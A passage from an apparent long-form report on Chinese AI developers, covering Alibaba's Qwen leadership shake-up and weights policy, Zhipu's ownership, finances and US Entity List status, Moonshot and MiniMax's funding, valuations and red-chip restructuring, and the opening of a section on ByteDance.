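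Lin has not explained why he left. A Qwen contributor wrote on X that she knew leaving had not been Lin's choice, but nobody has confirmed this. TMTPost also mentions pressure to meet performance targets and an internal judgment that the team's work was half-finished.

Management held a crisis meeting on the day of the announcement. LeMagIT, drawing on the Chinese business site 36Kr, reports that executives admitted to poor communication. Wu also blamed poor communication for the team's difficulty in getting computing power. Zhou Jingren, the head of the Tongyi Laboratory and chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, said instead that the shortage was real and that he was trying to relieve it, which is closer to what Lin had said in January. The executives also said that a team of about a hundred people was no longer big enough.

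Some staff also suspected that Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher whom Alibaba had recently hired, was there to replace Lin. Management said that Zhou Hao was reporting to Zhou Jingren only until the company settled his role.

### From the task force to a new head

Wu accepted the resignation and set up a Foundation Model Task Force, which he led with Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming. The company promised to spend more on AI and to continue its open-source work. Zhou temporarily took over Qwen, while Liu Dayiheng, already in charge of pre-training, took on post-training and coding.

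Alibaba then reorganised its AI work three times in three months. Later in March it put the Tongyi Laboratory, the Qwen app and several other AI businesses into a new division, Alibaba Token Hub, led by Wu. In April it created a technology committee with Wu as chair and Zhou as chief AI architect. In June it merged the unit that built the Qwen models with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which also reports to Wu. Zhou became chief scientist and head of a new institute for long-range research, and so lost control of the model team. Within days Chinese media reported that he had asked to leave, but Alibaba did not confirm this at the time.

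TMTPost reads these changes as centralisation. Alibaba had spent two decades giving its businesses more independence, but they all depend on a model that is expensive to build more than once.

In September Alibaba appointed Liu Dayiheng, a member of Lin's old team, head of the Qwen language models. Two employees told The Information that the appointment had made the team's leadership clearer (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). Liu completed his doctorate at Sichuan University in 2020, joined Alibaba a year later, and is named on the technical reports for Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, according to DoNews (*消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*, 2026).

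The departures did not visibly slow the releases. Alibaba brought out four more generations of models between April and November. Developers had also worried in March that Alibaba would lose interest in open weights without Lin, and its record on that has been mixed.

### Closed flagships and open smaller models

Alibaba uses the name Max for its most capable models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the Max line began in January 2025 and that Alibaba kept every Max model closed until August 2026. Some accounts date the turn towards closed models to September 2025 or April 2026, when it became more noticeable.

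| Release | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 family | Open |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max preview | Closed |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model | Open |
| By June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Qwen3.8-Max was therefore the exception. Quartz (2026) describes it as the first model of its scale that Alibaba decided to open. Alibaba returned to its older practice three months later with the successor, Qwen4-Max, released on November 16. Customers can use that model only through Alibaba's apps and its paid programming interface.

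Qwen4-Max is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, or piece of text. It uses 71 billion, compared with 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, so each answer needs less computing power, which helps a company short of chips. Access costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its own office-work test fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

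Alibaba's published scores for Qwen4-Max are uneven. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the model scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also tests coding, it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Nobody outside Alibaba had verified these results when the company launched the model.

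Alibaba has promised smaller Qwen4 models with open weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no names, sizes, licence or date. Google similarly offers open Gemma models alongside its stronger, closed Gemini models. The free models have to be good enough to attract developers but weak enough that some will pay for the better ones.

### Business choice or regulatory caution

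The business explanation is that Alibaba needs paying customers. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers have far less capital than their US competitors and need revenue to pay for large computing clusters. Alibaba has said that it will offer open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying users. It has also set a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which Jordamøn calculates would require growth of more than 40% a year.

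Competition can also explain why Alibaba made an exception in August and released Qwen3.8-Max as an open-weight model. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Zhipu took turns leading the open-weight rankings, and the release let Alibaba compete for the top spot again.

The regulatory explanation is based on timing. On October 16, 2026, between the two releases, the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of very capable models, including their weights. One of the proposed thresholds is 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) cites Qwen3.8-Max as a model large enough to qualify, and Qwen4-Max is the same size. Companies also had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*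 (2026) notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-weight releases.

A cautious company could well have decided to wait, but Alibaba has not said publicly that it did. The draft also promises simpler procedures for open-source technology, including automatic licences. Keeping the weights private would not exempt Alibaba from the rules, because running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export. However, a company that owns the servers could qualify for an automatic licence. Alibaba lists prices for Qwen4-Max in Singapore and Virginia.

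Business reasons explain more of Alibaba's record than the draft rules do. Alibaba was already withholding its Max models 21 months before the draft appeared, when Beijing was praising open source. Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference in July also gave business reasons. The draft rules may still have influenced the decision on Qwen4-Max, since they are the clearest change in Alibaba's circumstances between August and November.

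### Chips, rivals and the Pentagon's list

Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head, gives the group some protection against US export controls. LeMagIT compares T-Head's Zhenwu 810E to Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China. A successor, the V900, is due to go on sale in early 2027, and T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. While developing its own processors, Alibaba also announced a partnership with Nvidia in September 2025. In the week of Alibaba's November 2026 results, the US government moved to close a gap that Chinese cloud companies had used to get advanced chips.

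Alibaba can also profit when some of its competitors succeed. It owns a stake in MiniMax, whose models compete with Qwen, and it rents computing power to other AI developers. Alibaba's net profit more than tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the September quarter. *Alibaba-Quartalszahlen überraschen mit 443% mehr operativem Gewinn* (2026) attributes much of the increase to a rise in the market value of Alibaba's shareholdings across all industries, which could reverse if share prices fall.

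On June 8, 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its 1260H list of companies that it considers linked to the Chinese military. In February, it had posted a version that included Alibaba but soon withdrew it. According to CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*, the official reason is that Alibaba is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and so contributes to China's defence industrial base. Alibaba denies being a military company or part of any strategy to combine civilian and military technology, and threatened legal action in February.

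The listing bars Alibaba from US defence contracts but does not stop it from doing business in the United States, and its shares still trade in New York. Unlike inclusion on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the listing does not restrict what US companies may sell to Alibaba. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) notes that many observers see the listing as a possible first step towards tighter limits on trade and investment.

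## Zhipu's university origins, state investors and US Entity List designation

Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took money from several city governments. It has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the stricter of the two US lists, since January 2025. In January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, becoming the first large developer of general-purpose models to sell shares to the public. By August 2026 it had renamed itself Z.AI.

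### From a Tsinghua research group to GLM-5

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, two professors in Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, helped found Zhipu in June 2019. Their group studied how to extract and connect facts from large collections of text. It had built AMiner, a search service for academic papers and their authors, which later became a Zhipu product. Liu Debing became the company's chairman, and Zhang Peng, who had studied at Tsinghua, became its chief executive.

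Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) describes Zhipu as incubated at Tsinghua. The two still share people. Tang directs the Foundation Model Research Center at Tsinghua's AI institute, according to DIGITIMES, and Li sits on Zhipu's board. By late 2025 Zhipu held 86 patents in China and had applied for another 234. Its contracts give it ownership of what employees and certain advisers develop for it. This matters because some of them also work for a university.

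Zhipu's models are named after GLM, or General Language Model, a design that Tang's group published in 2021. The model learned to fill in stretches of text removed from a passage, writing the missing words in order and using the text on both sides. OpenAI's GPT models, by contrast, learned to predict each word only from the words before it. In 2022 Zhipu released the weights of GLM-130B, which had 130 billion parameters.

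Zhipu's newer models concentrate on programming. The company released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, in July 2025, followed by six more versions in about 11 months, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) explains that the company chose programming because code either runs or fails, which lets the training process reward the model automatically. The company hopes that skills learned on long coding tasks will carry over to other work.

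GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu spent a month training it further on long tasks. Comparing the two models is therefore a fairly clean test of how much this kind of training contributes. The share of tasks completed on Zhipu's own coding test rose by more than 50%, though nobody outside the company ran that test. Zhipu offers the model's most sensitive cyber abilities only to vetted security researchers.

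### Who controls the company

Zhipu has no single owner comparable to Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek. In April 2025 it registered for pre-listing tutoring with the Beijing securities regulator, and the documents described a group of shareholders who had agreed to vote together. Tang owned 7.4% directly. Liu owned only 0.3% but controlled another 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding vehicle. With Li, Zhang and other allies, they had almost 37%. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* reports that this was enough to make Tang and Liu the company's "actual controllers".

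The group consists of individuals and their investment vehicles, and does not include the university. New investors had reduced the group's share to 33.03% by the time of the Hong Kong listing. Zhipu has issued more shares since then, which would reduce it to about 28.6% if the members have neither bought nor sold any. Meituan held 4.27% before the listing, and the payments company Ant Group also invested.

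### Money from city governments

Zhipu raised more than 8.36 billion yuan in eight private rounds before it listed. Much of the money it raised in 2025 came from investors that belong to city or district governments.

| City | Investor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Hangzhou City Investment Group's industry fund and Shangcheng Capital | March 2025 | More than 1 billion yuan |
| Zhuhai | Huafa Group | March 2025 | 500 million yuan |
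| Chengdu | The city's high-tech zone | March 2025 | 300 million yuan |
| Shanghai | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group | July 2025 | 1 billion yuan |

These four investments add up to about 2.8 billion yuan, a third of the private total if all the money went into the parent company.

Local government funds usually want local economic benefits as well as a financial return, because their officials have to show growth and tax revenue. A fund may ask a company to register a subsidiary in the city, rent offices, hire local engineers or spend part of the money there. When Zhipu took the Hangzhou money, it said it would serve businesses in the surrounding province and the wider Yangtze delta. Cities can also become customers. Zhipu has built a system for municipal bus networks that monitors passenger traffic and estimates arrival times.

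Beijing's return on its investment in Zhipu includes prestige. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated the company's Hong Kong listing as a milestone that put the city at the forefront of the global race in large models.

The city investors probably have less power as shareholders now than they did in 2025. Zhipu's private investors had special rights, including a right to make the company buy back their shares, but these all ended with the listing. A city government can still influence Zhipu through contracts, subsidies and permits, but it could do that without owning any shares.

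### From installed software to rented models

In one year, Zhipu went from earning most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers to earning most of it by running the models itself and charging by use or subscription. The earlier approach suited banks, state companies and public bodies that wanted to keep their data on their own systems.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Share from installed models | Research spending (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) |
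|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 95.5% | 84 | 144 |
| 2023 | 125 | 90.4% | 529 | 788 |
| 2024 | 312 | 84.5% | 2,195 | 2,958 |
| January–June 2025 | 191 | 84.8% | 1,595 | 2,358 |
| January–June 2026 | 954 | 13.5% | 2,131 | 2,072 |

Zhipu took in more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it had revenue of 724 million yuan and lost 4.72 billion. Programmers account for much of the growth. Use of the paid platform rose more than fortyfold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, even though the average price roughly doubled. By then the platform had 7.4 million business and developer users.

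Zhipu reports its revenue by how customers get its models and does not show how much comes from public bodies. In the first half of 2025, its largest customer supplied 11% of revenue and its five largest together supplied 40%, so it did not depend on one large buyer in that period.

The new business needs far more computing power. When Zhipu installs a model, the customer provides the chips, but when Zhipu runs the model, it pays for them. Its direct cost of sales rose from 95 million to 702 million yuan, mostly because of computing fees. Gross profit, which is revenue minus these costs, fell from 50% to 26.4% of revenue. The paid platform nevertheless went from a tiny gross loss to a gross profit of 24.6% of its revenue.

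Training adds to Zhipu's computing bill, and the balance sheet gives some idea of the bill's size. At the end of June 2026 Zhipu owed 1.43 billion yuan in computing fees, twice as much as six months earlier. It had also paid about 1.24 billion yuan in advance, mainly for computing, up from 116 million at the end of 2025.

The net loss shrank by 12%, mainly because an accounting charge fell. Accounting rules had treated early investors' right to sell back their shares as a debt that grew over time, which added 429 million yuan to the loss in the first half of 2025. The listing ended that right, and the charge fell to 22 million. Zhipu's adjusted loss, which excludes this charge and share-based pay, rose by 12% to 1.96 billion yuan. Research spending was more than twice revenue, down from more than eight times a year earlier.

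### The shares since January 2026

Zhipu sold its first public shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.35 billion, most of it from 11 large investors who had committed to buy in advance, according to Conventus Law. The company planned to spend about 70% of the money on research. On January 8, the first day of trading, the shares rose more than 13% to HK$131.50, according to China Daily (2026).

Zhipu's shares reached HK$915 on April 1, the day after the company published its 2025 results. They gained 32% that day, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. In June Zhipu announced that it would also apply to list in Shanghai, where it wanted to issue shares equal to 2% to 8% of its capital. By then the market valued the company at about $83 billion, as Wu and Singh report in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's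 Sci-Tech Board listing*.

Zhipu used its high share price to raise money on July 13, selling 19.78 million new shares to professional investors at HK$1,588 each, for HK$31.4 billion (about 27.2 billion yuan). The sale raised seven times as much as the January offering but increased the number of shares by only 4.4%. The proceeds were also more than three times the total from all eight private rounds, and almost 14 times the adjusted loss for the previous half-year.

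If the June peak was HK$2,980, the later fall of more than 85% left the shares below about HK$450 by early December. That is less than a third of what investors paid in July, but possibly still more than three times the January price. Zhipu keeps the money it has already raised, but the fall makes its next share sale much less attractive. The reported pause in new mainland listings may also delay its planned Shanghai listing.

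### What the Entity List entry forbids

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List on January 16, 2025. In the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, it accused them of advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not describe a particular military project.

The restriction applies to goods, software and technology covered by the US Export Administration Regulations, including some products made outside the United States with US technology. *Entity List FAQs* (2025), published by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the list, explains that a supplier may need a licence to export these items to a listed company, re-export them from a third country, or transfer them within one country. The scope varies by entry. Zhipu's entry covers all items under the regulations, and officials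 refuse licences by default.

The Entity List entry does not stop US companies from buying Zhipu's services or downloading its models. It also does not stop Zhipu from using software that anyone can download, because published software generally falls outside the regulations. For example, Zhipu built the system that runs GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, on top of SGLang, an open-source program started by US university researchers.

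The Entity List does not ban investment, but separate US Treasury rules have restricted American investment in many Chinese AI companies since January 2, 2025. Zhipu excluded US investors from its Hong Kong offering.

Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large models itself. It later told prospective shareholders that it had not relied on any US-controlled item between 2022 and mid-2025. This is surprising because Zhipu trained large models in those years, and Nvidia's advanced chips are under US control. Part of the explanation may be that Zhipu rents much of its computing power and does not own those chips. However, it also bought some hardware, and its statement that it had not "relied on" controlled items leaves open the possibility that it used some.

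### The record since the designation

Zhipu continued to raise money after the designation, through all four city investments in the table and then the Hong Kong listing and the July share sale. The designation may have made the company more dependent on Chinese state investors by discouraging foreign ones. But the city investments also followed the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which made local governments eager to own part of an AI company, so the designation may have had little to do with them.

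Zhipu also kept releasing models. AISI's favourable result for GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks came a year and a half after the designation. That result is better evidence than Zhipu's own scores that the company stayed close to the frontier.

US companies also continued to distribute Zhipu's models. Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash under a false name on OpenRouter, a US service that gives developers access to models from many companies. According to the interim results announcement, it became the most used model there within a week. The US chipmaker Cerebras has offered GLM-4.6 from its own servers. The Entity List restricts exports of US goods and technology to Zhipu, whereas Cerebras is using a model that came from China.

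The effect on computing power is harder to measure. Zhipu now runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and has trained some of them on Huawei's. It says the limited memory of Chinese chips made it hard to process very long texts, so its engineers had to write special software to get around this. In June it agreed to pay 292 million yuan for 60% of XCore Sigma, an AI infrastructure developer. Zhipu says that running its models for programming tasks costs about the same on Chinese chips as on imported ones, but there is no independent check of this.

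Some of this work would have been necessary anyway, since US controls limit sales of the most advanced chips to all Chinese companies. The designation also makes it harder for Zhipu to buy the less advanced products that other Chinese developers can still get. Zhipu has grown quickly despite this barrier, but there is no way to tell from its record how much better its models would have been without it.

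### Sales to foreign governments

Zhipu also sells to customers abroad who want "sovereign AI", systems that a country can run within its borders and under its own control. Dealroom's *Zhipu AI* describes innovation centres in several countries and a focus on Southeast Asia.

OpenAI published its own account of this business in June 2025, describing Zhipu offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, and joint innovation centres in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. It also cited Zhipu's state funding and its leaders' contacts with senior Chinese officials. OpenAI argued that the aim was to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before US or European companies could establish themselves. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this argument, because a month earlier it had launched its own programme to sell AI infrastructure to governments.

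Zhipu says the same kind of product addresses customers' worries about data, since a ministry can run the model on its own servers and adapt it to its needs.

Zhipu's accounts suggest that its foreign business was small when OpenAI wrote about it. In the first half of 2025, installed models earned 18.8 million yuan outside mainland China, up from about 1.5 million in all of 2024. This was about 10% of the company's revenue. Almost all of it came from Malaysia and Singapore, and some of the customers may have been private businesses. A year later, installed models earned only 129 million yuan worldwide, including China, so foreign governments buying them cannot have supplied more than 13.5% of revenue.

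OpenAI may still have been right about the long-term aim despite the low revenue, because a government's first AI system can influence what it buys for years. A government can fairly easily replace an open-weight model that runs on ordinary servers, but switching is much harder if its contract with Zhipu also covers the chips, surrounding software and maintenance staff.

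## Moonshot and MiniMax as venture-funded start-ups

Moonshot and MiniMax sold shares to larger technology companies and venture capital funds, since neither had a hedge fund or cloud business to pay for its research. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026, a day after Zhipu. Moonshot was still private in early December and aiming to list in early 2027.

### Moonshot and the contest for chatbot users

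Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in early 2023, after working at Google and Meta and teaching at Tsinghua. As a doctoral student he had helped design Transformer-XL, a language model that could use more of the preceding text than earlier ones. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, first attracted attention because it could read long documents.

Alibaba, an early investor in Moonshot, reported paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company in the year to March 2024, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that percentage. Tencent and the venture firm Gaorong took part in a round of more than $300 million in 2024, according to Exame's *A startup chinesa que desafia o Vale do Silício* (2025). Alibaba and Tencent, which both own part of Moonshot, also have their own models.

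Chinese AI companies spent heavily that year to win chatbot users. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, was free, so the company paid both for the advertising that attracted users and for the computing power to answer their questions. ByteDance could promote its rival chatbot, Doubao, on its own video app, whereas Moonshot had to buy advertising from other companies. Moonshot has not published what it spent.

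MiniMax's accounts give some idea of how expensive it was to attract users. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $32.8 million on selling and distribution, more than its revenue of $30.4 million (MiniMax, 2026). A year later, this spending had fallen to $27.0 million, mainly because the company had cut back on promotion, while revenue had almost quadrupled.

### Open weights and Moonshot's rising valuation

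DeepSeek's success in early 2025 suggested that publishing model weights was a cheaper way to become known. Moonshot had previously kept Kimi's weights and training methods private, according to Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding*. It then began to publish its models, including Kimi K2 in July 2025. Developers could try the weights for free, and those who didn't want to run such a large model themselves could pay Moonshot for access.

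Yang told staff in a December 2025 letter that revenue from selling model access abroad had grown fourfold thanks to the Kimi K2 Thinking model, according to etnet's *Kimi完成5億美元C輪融資* (2025). He also said the number of paying users had grown by 170% a month from September to November. But Moonshot launched subscriptions only in September, so the growth may have started from a small base, and Yang gave no totals for users or revenue in the letter.

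Investors valued Moonshot at almost 12 times as much in October 2026 as they had the previous December.

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Latest annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Not published |
| Early 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion | Not published |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 million (April) |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | $300 million (June) |
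| By October 2026 | Not published | About $50 billion | $1 billion (August) |

Annual recurring revenue is usually the current month's income from subscriptions and regular use multiplied by twelve, which is what a company would earn in a year if nothing changed. Moonshot's figure more than tripled in the two months around the release of Kimi K3. AKE's *China* (2026), a consultancy note, reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. Moonshot expects annual recurring revenue of $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The revenue figures come mostly from unnamed people and financial advisers, and Moonshot has not published audited accounts.

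Investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion, about 50 times its annual recurring revenue. MiniMax, which is publicly listed, reported annual recurring revenue of $800 million for August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Its shares were then almost 80% below their March peak, when the company was worth nearly $60 billion, as wallstreetONLINE's *MiniMax vervierfacht Umsatz* reports. That implies a market value of roughly $12 billion, or only 15 times annual recurring revenue. The shares have fallen further since, so Moonshot may struggle to list at the price its last private investors paid.

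### What MiniMax earns and spends

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax around the end of 2021. According to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), he had been a vice-president at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for image recognition. MiniMax built consumer apps around its own models from the start. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, let people chat with virtual characters, and Hailuo AI generates video. MiniMax said in its Hong Kong prospectus that its products had served more than 212 million people by September 2025, a cumulative total that includes people who had stopped using them.

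| Item | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| From apps | $21.2 million | $42.6 million |
| From model access and business services | $9.2 million | $73.9 million |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research spending | $124.3 million | $296.9 million |
| Net loss | $402.2 million | $358.0 million |
| Adjusted loss | $138.7 million | $293.0 million |

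In one year, MiniMax went from earning most of its revenue through apps to earning most of it from developers and businesses, a shift as quick as Zhipu's. MiniMax's half-year revenue was higher than the $79.0 million it earned in all of 2025 but lower than the $144.5 million analysts had expected.

MiniMax's adjusted loss, which excludes much the same items as Zhipu's and is the better guide to the business, more than doubled. The company spent more than two and a half times its revenue on research, and that spending rose largely because of the computing power it rented to train models.

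MiniMax can afford such losses for some time. Its listing raised HK$4.82 billion, or about $615 million, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. Its cash and similar assets rose by only about $270 million in that half-year, which suggests it used up roughly $340 million. In July it raised another HK$16.04 billion by selling shares and bonds. Together with the $1.32 billion it held at the end of June, this would cover nearly five years at the same rate, although its spending is growing and it may have to repay the bonds.

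### Customers at home and abroad

One explanation for MiniMax's foreign sales is that Chinese customers are unwilling to pay for AI. 卜, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, points to more established subscription habits abroad. The 2025 figures fit this view. Caixin Global's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026) reports, based on the prospectus, that 73.1% of revenue came from overseas, and the full-year share was also above 70%.

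The 2026 figures fit it less well. In the first half of the year, MiniMax's revenue in mainland China grew more than fivefold, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million. Revenue elsewhere grew just over threefold, from $21.9 million to $70.8 million, falling from 71.8% to 60.8% of the total. MiniMax therefore earned 39% of its revenue in a country that makes up less than a fifth of the world economy, which hardly suggests a shortage of paying Chinese customers.

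The explanation probably holds better for consumers than for businesses. Chinese consumers can choose among several free chatbots, so it is hard to sell them a subscription. Developers and companies pay for model access because they use it in their own work. MiniMax's mainland revenue grew fastest while its sales to developers and businesses were starting to rise rapidly, which suggests that these sales account for much of the increase, though the results do not show this directly.

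Moonshot is also looking for customers abroad. In October it advertised a sales job in Singapore, where it has had a subsidiary since July 2023, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows*. Moonshot has not published its revenue by country, so the explanation cannot yet be tested on its sales.

### The red-chip structure

Both companies raised money through a red-chip structure, in which investors own a Chinese business through a company incorporated abroad:

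Foreign investor → offshore holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands → Chinese operating company

The investor buys shares in the holding company, which can own the Chinese company through subsidiaries. Where Chinese law restricts foreign ownership, as in some internet and telecoms services, the holding company can instead use contracts that give it control of the Chinese company and a claim to its profits. A company controlled by such contracts is called a variable interest entity, or VIE.

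Moonshot's VIE structure makes its ownership look different in China than it does offshore. Caixin Global's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that Yang held about 79% of the Chinese company, while investors had put more than $2.2 billion into the business offshore. Someone who looked only at the Chinese registry would have thought that Yang owned most of Moonshot.

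Founders used the structure to get access to foreign money. A fund could buy and sell shares in a Cayman company without moving money through China's exchange controls. The company could also list in Hong Kong or New York, and until March 2023 it didn't need approval from Chinese regulators to do so.

Chinese regulators have long disliked the structure because it makes ownership hard to trace. Zawya's *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* cites three people who said the NDRC was also worried about weak oversight of how companies used the money they raised. In March 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their structures before listing. This was not yet a complete ban. *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026) reports that in June the commission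 approved the Hong Kong listing of Momenta, a self-driving company incorporated offshore.

The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China* reports that the commission went further in November, telling law firms that red-chip companies set up after the 2023 rules must move their legal home to China before listing abroad. By then it had approved only six red-chip companies for Hong Kong in 2026. Sources' counts for 2025 range from fewer than 30 to 50, but even the lower count means a steep fall.

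MiniMax listed two months before the March announcement and kept its Cayman company. Moonshot, founded around the time the 2023 rules took effect, has had to dismantle its offshore structure. According to wallstreetONLINE's *50 Milliarden*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Moonshot is buying back its investors' offshore shares so that they can reinvest the money in the Chinese company. The work was nearly finished in November. It is complicated because each investor may have negotiated different rights, which the new shares have to replace under Chinese law. Employees' share options also need replacing.

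StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, acted earlier, converting its main Chinese company on April 3 into a joint-stock company, the form it needs for a direct listing. Its investors include Shanghai state funds, which need official approval to invest abroad, so an offshore structure was awkward for them as well as for the regulator.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing around the beginning of September and may raise up to $5 billion. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it was also considering Shanghai, because it needs cash and Hong Kong has a long queue of applicants. Moonshot faces other obstacles besides the queue and the weak market. The Straits Times cites a report that regulators have opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek. Recurrent.ai, an AI software company that Yang co-founded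 before Moonshot and that owns shares in Moonshot, accuses Yang and the chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, of wrongdoing and is demanding compensation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026) reported in October that the two sides were negotiating a settlement.

### From dollar funds to Chinese companies and state money

Several of Moonshot's early investors are venture firms that manage dollar funds, which raise money largely from investors outside China. They include HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the US firm Sequoia, and 5Y Capital. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent became important investors in 2024. They too invested through offshore vehicles, so the share of Chinese money in Moonshot rose well before the company's legal structure became more Chinese.

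Moonshot's funding shifted gradually toward Chinese investors. IDG Capital, an international investment firm, led the December 2025 round with $150 million. Meituan's venture arm, Long-Z, led the May 2026 round, which also included the state-owned China Mobile, the investment firm CPE Yuanfeng and Tsinghua Capital, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. Reports do not name the investors in Moonshot's two latest rounds, so the current balance between foreign and Chinese money is unknown.

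Both governments have encouraged this change, the United States through the Treasury's investment rules and China through an April 2026 NDRC instruction to AI companies about accepting US capital. Investors from other countries can still take part, especially once a company has listed. MiniMax's offering attracted Mirae Asset of South Korea and Eastspring, an Asian fund manager, alongside Alibaba and the Chinese fund manager E Fund, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*.

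Moving the holding company to China could discourage foreign venture funds even if they are still allowed to invest. They may have to wait 12 months after a listing before selling their shares, and China's exchange controls may then apply when they take the money out of the country. Chinese companies and state funds that invest in yuan have less reason to worry about getting their money out.

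## ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei as established companies building models

ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei pay for their models out of older businesses, so they don't have to raise money from new investors before each training run. Four years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, none of them clearly has the best Chinese language model, though they also want rather different things from their models. Many observers had expected companies like these to lead AI development in China because they had money for chips, years of user data, and apps that could offer a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

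| Company | What pays for the models | What the company mainly wants from them | Newest language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Advertising and shopping on its video apps | A dominant assistant, and eventually parity with the best US labs | Seed 2.1 (June 2026) |
| Tencent | Games, advertising and payments | Better games, office software and messaging | Hy4 (November 2026) |
| Baidu | Search advertising | Cloud revenue to replace shrinking advertising | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview (November 2026) |
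| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and phones | Customers for its AI chips | openPangu-2.0-Pro (July 2026) |

### ByteDance's audience and its closed models

ByteDance runs Douyin, China's leading short-video app, and created TikTok for users abroad. Its chatbot, Doubao, is the most popular in China and had passed 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

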